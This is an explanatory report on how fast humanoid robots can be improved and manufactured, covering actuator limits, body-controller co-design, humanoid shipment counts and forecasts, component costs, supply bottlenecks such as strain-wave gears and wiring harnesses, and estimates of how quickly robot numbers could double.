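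For these tasks, one robot with twice the throughput does the work of two. Better software can therefore have the same effect as producing more robots, and the maker can copy it to every robot with the same body. But the gain from avoiding failures ends at 100% success. Raising FIND's success rate from 71.9% to 100% would complete only 39% more tasks in the same number of attempts. After that, a robot has to work faster to do more, and eventually it reaches the limits on torque and heat.

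Practice also takes up robot time. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supplemented it with a learned simulator, a network that generates video of what would happen after each movement. The team found that existing simulators of this kind model contact poorly, partly because they learn from demonstrations that include few failures. Training the simulator on the robot's real attempts made it more accurate, and the team then used it to generate extra practice for the controller. The controller's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, and the team attributes an improvement of 11.6% to the simulated practice.

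### Three trained robots at their limits

A controller that keeps improving will eventually reach the limits of its robot's body. Nguyen and colleagues looked for those limits in three simulated four-legged robots. Each learned to walk by reinforcement learning, then trained separately for speed, steps and recovery from pushes. The team repeated the training ten times with different random starting points, and the table gives the median results. Each push is measured as a sudden change in the robot's velocity.

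| | Cheetah | Bear | Giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 33 kg | 110 kg | 91 kg |
| Leg length | 0.48 m | 0.74 m | 1.30 m |
| Gear reduction | 6 | 20 | 80 |
| Top speed | 3.6 m/s | 4.3 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| Highest step | 0.12 m | 0.12 m | 0.20 m |
| Largest push survived | 7.9 m/s | 8.6 m/s | 5.3 m/s |

The actuators limited top speed in all three designs. Cheetah's knee ran out of torque, and Giraffe's hip reached its limits on both torque and speed. Bear was close to neither maximum, but a motor has less torque available as it turns faster. The simulation used this relation:

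available torque = peak torque × (1 − speed / top speed)

At 60% of its top speed, a motor can deliver only 40% of its peak torque. Bear's motors could therefore be delivering all the torque available at their current speed while staying well below both their peak torque and their top speed.

Giraffe's legs were 2.7 times as long as Cheetah's. By the square-root rule for walking speed, Giraffe should have been about 65% faster, but it was 40% slower. Its 80:1 gears probably explain much of the difference, because they limit how fast its joints can turn.

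The actuators also limited how well Bear and Giraffe recovered from pushes, but Cheetah's had capacity to spare. The team suggests that Cheetah's smaller body may move too quickly for a controller that issues only 50 commands a second. All three robots used the least of their motors' capacity when climbing steps. The training rewarded a robot more for staying upright than for trying a higher step and falling, so the controllers learned to avoid higher steps. Better motors would have helped these robots little on steps unless the training also changed.

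A robot that has reached an actuator's limit might still run faster with the same torque by using a different gait. The models are also approximate. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt four commercial robots in the same way, the models had 84% to 111% of the real robots' mass and larger errors in how that mass was distributed. When they added similar errors to the three test robots, the main differences between the designs remained.

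### Letting software redesign the body

Even when actuators are the limit, software can help by designing better ones. Engineers usually design the body first and pass a model of it to a control team, who develop a controller and report any problems. Nguyen and colleagues note that each round requires new drawings and a training run, so a team completes only a few. The team therefore has to settle choices such as leg length before it knows much about their effects.

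Co-design optimises a robot's body and controller together. In one common form, an outer loop proposes a body, and an inner loop finds a good controller for it and scores the pair in simulation. The outer loop uses the scores to propose better bodies. Each body needs its own controller because a controller tuned for a different body would make the new one look worse than it is.

Co-design relies on quick approximations and a guided search because there are too many possible designs to try each one. Twenty design choices with ten options each give 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at one per millisecond would take about three billion years.

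In *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026) used co-design to develop an actuator for a jumping leg. They first simulated the Unitree G1 humanoid to find the torque and speed its hips and knees need. Torque peaked at 139 N·m in a jump, 109 N·m on stairs and 103 N·m in fast walking. But fast walking needed higher joint speeds than stairs, so the best actuator for one task may not be the best for another.

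For each of seven basic motor layouts, the team simulated 1,000 designs and fitted a formula that could quickly predict the performance of other designs. They then ran a search that varied the motor, the gears and the torque that the hip and knee apply at each moment of the jump. The search tested 48 candidates at a time, kept the best and altered them to produce the next set. It aimed for a high jump and a high rated torque density. Rated torque here means the continuous torque at a current density commonly used for naturally cooled motors.

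| | Commercial actuator | Optimised design | Built prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.896 kg | 0.689 kg | 0.729 kg |
| Gear reduction | 9 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Rated torque | 20 N·m | 25.8 N·m | 26 N·m |
| Rated torque density | 22.3 N·m/kg | 37.4 N·m/kg | 35.7 N·m/kg |
| Predicted jump height | 0.930 m | 1.008 m | |
| Measured jump height at twice the rated torque | 0.750 m | | 0.840 m |

On paper, the optimised design has about 68% more rated torque density than the commercial actuator but jumps only about 8% higher. It delivers 29% more torque and weighs 23% less. Using two of the lighter actuators saves only about 0.4 kg on a test leg that carries a 5.5 kg load. The higher gear reduction also lowers the maximum speed from 320 to 250 turns a minute.

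The prototype's torque density was close to the planned value and about 60% higher than the commercial actuator's. At twice the rated torque, the prototype jumped 12% higher than the commercial actuator, but about 17% lower than predicted. The motor's measured performance and the actuator's extra weight explained about two-thirds of the shortfall. Huang and colleagues attribute the rest to unmodeled effects in the gears, test rig and control. The prototype's measured advantage was larger than expected because the commercial actuator fell even further short of its own prediction.

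How large the gain appears also depends on which commercial actuator the prototype is compared with. According to the formula fitted to the actuator survey discussed earlier, a typical unit with the prototype's peak torque would weigh about 0.90 kg. The prototype is 19% lighter, which is within the formula's typical error.

Neither goal rewarded gentle contact, a long working life or a low price. With the same rotor, raising the gear reduction from 9 to 32.6 would multiply the reflected inertia by 13. A smaller rotor would offset some of that increase, but an actuator optimised for jumping could still be worse at landing or handling delicate objects. Software can optimise only for qualities that engineers manage to measure and include, one of the obstacles Burden identified.

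### Robots that add parts to themselves

A robot might also change its body after it leaves the factory. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots. Their definition of robot metabolism allows a robot to receive energy and more of the parts it already contains, but allows help only from robots made of the same parts.

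The experiments used motorised bars called Truss Links. Each weighs 280 g, extends from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars crawled together and formed two flat shapes, which joined, slid off a ledge and folded into a pyramid with four triangular faces. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it like a walking stick. This made it 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope, though it moved at only about 3 mm per second. In another test, the pyramid dropped a bar that had lost power and replaced it with a new one.

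The bars that Columbia Engineering's announcement *Robot Metabolism* describes as self-assembling had a lot of human help. In every physical experiment, an operator controlled them from a keyboard, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. People also built the bars, which cost more than $200 each in materials, and designed the terrain. During 37 attempts to fold a pyramid, the team moved an obstacle and flattened the carpet. It first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In a different setup, an existing pyramid lifted the parts of the next one into place. This worked in three of ten attempts.

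In principle, AI could replace the operator. Wyder and colleagues tried random movements in 2,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each. The bars often joined into flat shapes but never formed a pyramid, so building one would require a controller that can plan the steps. The team's simulator was too slow to train such a controller. It was also inaccurate: a triangle of bars crawled about six times as far per cycle in simulation as on the real carpet.

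Even with a perfect controller, a seven-bar robot would need seven bars from a factory, with their motors, batteries and circuits. Robot metabolism could increase the number of working robots by making repairs easier, but it doesn't manufacture new parts. Larger structures also come apart more easily, because a robot's weight grows in proportion to the number of bars, while the holding force of its magnetic connections grows more slowly.

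### How much time faster design saves

AI could greatly speed up the design of robot bodies, but someone still has to build and test them. Suppose that a design cycle takes 12 months, with 4 months for design and simulation and 8 months for ordering parts, building prototypes and testing them. If AI makes design and simulation ten times faster, the 4 months become 0.4, and the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of:

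12 / (0.4 + 8) = 1.43

The cycle now takes 8.4 months. Even if design and simulation took no time, it would take 8 months, only 1.5 times as fast as the original cycle.

Parts of the design work are already very fast. Nguyen and colleagues' software turns a list of dimensions and motors into a simulated humanoid in about 0.2 seconds, without engineering drawings. Updating the hardware takes longer. Huang and colleagues improved their search method after building their actuator, and now plan to build another from the new results.

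Halving the other 8 months would help much more than speeding up design further. Together with the tenfold faster design, it would cut the cycle to 4.4 months, 2.7 times as fast as the original. A robot maker could save some of those 8 months by machining or printing parts itself instead of waiting for suppliers. It could also use standard connections between modules, so engineers could replace an actuator without redesigning the limb around it.

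Better simulation could also reduce the number of cycles. A new robot that needs three 12-month cycles takes 36 months to develop. With faster design and one fewer prototype, it would take two 8.4-month cycles, or 16.8 months, 2.1 times as fast. Measurements from the first prototype can help eliminate a later one. In Huang and colleagues' test, such measurements explained most of the error in the predicted jump, so the next simulation could start from more accurate values.

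How far software can improve a robot body depends on how much engineers can learn without building anything. According to an article in Inference Magazine, AI should reduce the number of prototypes but not eliminate them, which would make building and testing the main constraint. The article describes new touch sensors and artificial muscles funded by ARIA, a British research agency. AI could suggest materials for them or decide where to place the sensors, but its models need data from real experiments. A simulation also can't fully replace a month of hard use as a test of whether a touch-sensitive skin will last.

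Endurance tests are especially hard to shorten. A hand that makes 10,000 grasps a day needs 50 days to reach 500,000. Testing ten hands at once gives engineers a better estimate of how often the design fails, but each hand still takes 50 days. Doubling the pace would cut this to 25 days, but the motors would run hotter and might fail in ways they wouldn't in normal use. The maker could start selling the hand before the test ends, but customers might then discover wear problems before the engineers do.

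## How fast robot bodies can be manufactured

Humanoid robot makers say more about their planned production capacity than about how many robots they deliver, and the two numbers can differ enormously.

### What makers have shipped and what they plan

Estimates of the world's humanoid robot output in 2025 range from about 13,000, according to CGTN (2026), to 16,000, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counts more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), which brings the nine-month total to over 38,000.

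Other counts for the first half differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counts only Chinese makers. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000. The counters may define "humanoid" differently, since some makers also sell two-armed robots on wheels.

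| Maker | Shipped or built | Capacity or target | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 in the first half of 2026, about 4,600 in the third quarter | – | At most about $31,000 on average |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 in the first half, about 4,200 in the third quarter | – | About $13,500 for the G1 |
| UBTECH | About 1,000 in the first half, 3,200 in the third quarter | 5,000 of its Walker S series in 2026 | – |
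| PrimeBOT | 10,000 built by 8 November 2026 | – | From about $3,000 |
| Tesla | 150 to 500 in 2025 | 1 million a year at its first plant | Reported aim of $20,000 |
| Figure | 150 to 500 in 2025 | – | – |

The first-half and third-quarter figures come from Counterpoint, and the quarterly ones are calculated from each maker's share of 16,000. AgiBot's average price is its first-half revenue, reported in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), divided by its shipments. The revenue includes anything else the company sold, so the true average is probably lower. PrimeBOT's figures come from Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, and the prices for Unitree and Tesla come from Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

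Neither Figure nor 1X reached Counterpoint's top five in the third quarter, so by this count each shipped fewer than about 800 robots.

Tesla has the widest gap between plans and output. In October 2026, it announced that it had started producing its humanoid, Optimus, in Fremont, California, but Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that the company gave neither a unit count nor a price. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to make 20,000 a week (about a million a year) by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026).

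Tesla's first Optimus robots won't go to customers. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks and collect training data. Musk now expects to deliver robots to outside companies in late 2027, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to hands, durability and AI.

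Few of the robots shipped so far work in manufacturing. Counterpoint finds that more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection, and only 13%, or about 2,900 robots, to manufacturing. In the third quarter, factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The recent growth therefore shows how fast people and conventional machines can build humanoids, but not yet how fast production would be if humanoids helped.

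### From 10,000 to a million a year

Going from 10,000 robots a year to 1,000,000 is a hundredfold increase:

log₂(1,000,000 / 10,000) = 6.6 doublings

If output doubled every year, this would take 6.6 years. In the third quarter, the industry was already shipping robots at a rate of about 64,000 a year, which leaves four doublings.

Counterpoint projects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, up from its count of 16,000 for 2025, so shipments would double about every seven months. China expects more than 100,000 robots to be produced in 2026.

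Longer-range forecasts project slower growth. IDC (2026) expects shipments to pass 510,000 a year by 2030. Shipments would have to double every 14 months to reach that level from Counterpoint's 50,000. The research firm Omdia forecasts nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, up from 13,000 in 2025 (Gizmochina, 2026). That is a doubling every 16 months.

Doubling the number of robots is easier when they are small and simple. PrimeBOT went from 5,000 to 10,000 personal robots in two weeks, but a $3,000 companion robot needs far less torque than one that carries boxes. If shipments of small robots soar, the number of robots could reach a million with little increase in the physical work they can do.

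### Where the money goes

McKinsey puts the parts of a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and cites less than $20,000 as the common long-term target. The table applies its cost shares to a robot with $50,000 of parts:

| Part | Share of cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $20,000–30,000 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $5,000–10,000 |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | $5,000–7,500 |
| Structure | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |
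| Batteries | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |
| Everything else, including wiring and cooling | 10–15% | $5,000–7,500 |

The actuators alone would use up the whole $20,000. A free wiring harness would save less than 15%, because the last row also includes cooling and other items.

Unitree's G1 sells for less than half of McKinsey's lowest figure for parts cost, but it is the size of a child and can use much smaller actuators. Its price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a robot that can lift heavy parts in a factory.

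Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The figure is about three for the whole economy and between one and ten for most of the industries listed. At three doublings per halving, cutting the cost from $50,000 to $20,000 would take about four doublings of production. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling per halving for robots, but Forethought notes that ARK doesn't publish the underlying data.

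### Who makes the scarce parts

Tesla's Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says that the weakest link in the supply chain will set its output, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Suppose that each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out of stock on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that every part is available is then:

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

The factory would have a complete set of parts on only 37% of days. Manufacturers keep spare stock to cover short gaps in supply, but the stock doesn't help when a supplier can't expand production.

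McKinsey sorts the main parts by how likely they are to run short. Motors, batteries, cameras and ordinary bearings carry a low risk because carmakers and electronics companies already buy them in huge numbers. The highest risks are in precision parts and in sensors that measure force:

| Part | Makers | What slows new supply |
|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave gears | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco, Leaderdrive | Precise machining, special tooling and long approval tests |
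| Planetary roller screws | SKF and some Asian companies | Long lead times and few substitutes |
| Compact linear guides | Bosch Rexroth, Hiwin, THK | Approval of versions small and tough enough for robots |
| Six-axis force sensors | ATI Industrial Automation, OnRobot | Careful calibration with little automation |
| Touch sensors | Mostly start-ups | No standard design |
| Rare-earth magnets | China does about 90% of processing | Export licences |

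A planetary roller screw resembles the screw drives described earlier, but threaded rollers between the screw and the nut let it bear heavier loads.

Magnets are the clearest case of politics affecting supply. China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths, and McKinsey reports that changes to China's export licensing have unsettled the market. Musk has said that magnet shortages affected Optimus production. Since Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoids, tighter licensing would hurt their foreign competitors more than it would reduce world production.

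Adding capacity to make gears will probably take a year or two. Forethought estimates one to two years for a new factory, though very ambitious projects have taken less than one. McKinsey describes a large automotive supplier that went from having no humanoid business to being a key actuator maker in under two years. The supplier already knew how to make precision parts, which a newcomer would have to learn.

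A company can build four factories at once, so a two-year wait doesn't by itself limit growth to one doubling every two years. The larger obstacle is that few companies will build that many when demand is uncertain. In what McKinsey calls a scaling dilemma, suppliers won't invest in special production lines while volumes are low, and volumes stay low while the parts are expensive. Large, reliable orders would break this cycle, and Tesla may be starting to provide them. In September 2026, it approved three companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce Optimus components.

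Production of one part, such as hands, can lag far behind production of the rest of the robot. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, while its spin-off AgiLink had made just over 15,000 dexterous hands in total, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. That is enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots. Many robots can greet visitors or dance without dexterous hands, but few could assemble another robot without them.

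### Why people still assemble wiring harnesses

Wire is plentiful, but turning it into harnesses takes a lot of labour. Machines cut the wires, strip the ends and crimp on metal terminals. A worker then lays the wires along a full-size board with pegs, pushes the terminals into connectors and tapes the bundle. Another worker threads the finished harness through the product.

Trommnau and colleagues found in 2019 that people still did most of this work by hand. Wires are harder for machines to place than rigid parts because they sag, spring back and catch on each other. Harnesses also come in so many versions that a machine built for one might soon have no use, and low-wage labour has usually cost less than such a machine. Specialised machines can now also splice and tape, but none routes a whole harness, and laboratory robots are only beginning to press single wires into clamps. AI models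 that predict how objects move may help robots anticipate how a wire will bend and correct it sooner.

Making and fitting the wiring harness is the step where interconnect most directly obstructs robots building robots, but it wouldn't stop people from building a million robots a year. If each harness took ten hours to make and fit, a million robots would need 10 million hours of work, or about 5,000 people working 2,000 hours a year. A billion robots a year would need 5 million people. Manual wiring would therefore limit a fully automatic factory long before it limited one that employs people.

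A designer can also remove much of the work. In a leg with six actuators spaced 15 cm apart, running a separate cable from the torso to each one takes:

15 + 30 + 45 + 60 + 75 + 90 = 315 cm

These are six different cables, and five of them have to pass other actuators. Chaining the actuators, as Menlo does in Asimov 1, takes six identical 15 cm cables, or 90 cm in total. A machine can make identical short cables in bulk. The assembly robot then only has to plug in each end, though it still has to line up the plug and detect if it jams.

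Connectors built into the actuator housings could replace even those cables, if bolting two parts together also joined their contacts. The contacts would need tighter tolerances and good seals, so some of the cost would move from assembly to machining. Robot makers' changes for reliability can also reduce assembly work. For example, Figure removed moving cables from its robot's forearm, which also left fewer to install.

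### Two routes to a one-year doubling

Forethought and Binder both conclude that robots could double in number, or an automated economy in output, about once a year. Forethought gets there in two ways. One compares what American manufacturers produced in 2022 with the value of their buildings and machines:

$5.4 trillion of capital / $2.6 trillion of output a year = 2.1 years

If factories made only more factories and machines, they would take about two years to produce their own value. Forethought adjusts for labour costs, which that figure leaves out, and for automated factories running day and night. It also expects AI management to make production two to four times faster. With these adjustments, its estimate is about a year or less.

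A weakness of this method is that it treats all manufacturing capital as interchangeable. The $5.4 trillion includes bakery ovens, for example, which can't cut gears.

The other method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do six times as much, by working around the clock and matching the most productive people:

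$100,000 per robot / (6 × $40,000 a year) = 0.42 years

This method gives an estimate of five months, but a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will run for perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, each year's production would have to pay for much more new factory space. Rushed construction also costs more. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year or less because AI would replace paid engineers and managers. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on its other one.

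Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry uses. In outline, the calculation looks for the fastest growth rate at which every industry satisfies:

output = materials used by all industries + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

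Unlike Forethought's ratio, this requires the economy to make the right things in the right proportions. More steelworks need more electricity, which needs more generators, which need more steel. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to people instead of growth, doubling would take 20 months.

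| | Forethought | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AI controls robots that can do any physical job | AI does the thinking and operates the machines |
| Actuators | Today's technology at about $100,000 per robot | A small share of output, so a tenfold rise in robot and chip costs changes little |
| Doubling time | About a year or less | About a year, or under two with construction delays |

Both estimates start when AI can do the work, not today. Binder adds a build-up period because the necessary robots and machine tools don't exist yet. During the build-up, electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

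Making ten million robots a year would require 200 times the output Counterpoint projects for 2026. If "a few years" means four, output would have to double about every six months. Even if humanoid makers could buy all of today's precision gears, they would have enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, so gear production would have to grow 20-fold.

Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because cheaper robots let the same factories build more of them. It estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The 6.6 doublings from 10,000 to a million robots would then take 4.7 years instead of 6.6.

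### What could slow the doubling

Replacing worn-out robots takes up part of the factories' output. Suppose that factories make enough robots to double the population every year if none ever failed. Continuous growth at that pace is 69% a year. If a constant share of the robots wears out each year, then:

doubling time = 0.69 / (0.69 − 1 / average working life in years)

| Average working life | Time for the population to double |
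|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | Never, because the population shrinks |

No humanoid has a long enough record in heavy work to show which row applies. Musk lists reliability and service life among the problems Tesla still has to solve.

Binder's model suggests that short robot lifetimes would not slow growth much. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much for each year of work, and the model's growth rate barely changes when robots and chips cost ten times as much. Owners can also replace a worn hand without scrapping the robot. Industrial arms, cranes and excavators, whose durability is better established than that of humanoids, would do much of the work in an automated economy. But short-lived robots also use up more gears, and paying more for gears doesn't immediately increase their supply.

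This is a general problem with treating scarcity as a matter of cost. A table with 402 industries is probably too coarse to distinguish strain-wave gears from ordinary ones, so averaging could hide a shortage of strain-wave gears. Binder expects investors to respond to shortages by bidding up prices and investing in new capacity. That wouldn't help much in the first year, but it could plausibly work over several years, especially if designers can switch to cycloidal gears, which McKinsey considers easier to scale up.

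Some tasks may also be hard to automate because they depend on feel, such as routing cables or freeing a jammed part. Binder replies that people displaced from other jobs could do them. If people had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take 4.3 years, during which robots could learn the remaining tasks. If people had to handle one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, which would take 2.3 years. Both figures assume that enough of the displaced workers live near the factories and want the jobs.

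Construction can be quick when the building already exists. The last cars left Tesla's old line at Fremont in early May 2026, and less than six months later the company announced that it was making robots there. The new line is designed to make a million robots a year, but Tesla expects output to rise slowly at first. New gear plants, mines and power stations will often have to be built from scratch. Binder's estimate of under two years allows for such delays, while Forethought's one-year estimate relies on other gains to outweigh them.

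### If actuator output doubles only every two years

The growth models can be tested against a slower supply of actuators. Suppose that makers can assemble 50,000 robots this year and double that capacity every year, while the supply of precision gears for their actuators doubles only every two years. If S is the number of robots that this year's gears could equip, annual output after t years is the smaller of:

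50,000 × 2ᵗ and S × 2^(t/2)

Gears become the limit when the two are equal. How soon that happens depends on how much of today's gear production humanoid makers can buy, since makers of factory robots and other machines want the same parts:

| Share of gears available | Robots they could equip now | When gears become the limit | Time to reach 1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500,000 | After 6.6 years, at 5 million a year | 4.3 years |
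| 20% | 100,000 | After 2 years, at 200,000 a year | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 50,000 | Immediately | 8.6 years |

If the robot industry could use every gear produced, it could pass a million robots a year before the slower growth in gear supply held it back. With only a tenth of the gears, reaching a million would take twice as long. Once gears are the limit, robot output doubles every two years, however quickly factories install wiring or AI improves. The number of robots in use soon grows at the same pace. Doubling every two years multiplies output by 32 over ten years, compared with about 1,000 for annual doubling.

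Robot makers could respond by using fewer scarce gears. Wheels can replace legs on a smooth factory floor, and a simple gripper can replace a hand with dozens of tiny actuators. Halving the number of the scarcest gears in each robot would double output once, as much as two years of growth in gear supply would. For output to double every year again, gear makers would have to expand twice as fast, which would require machine tools, skilled staff and customers willing to order years ahead.
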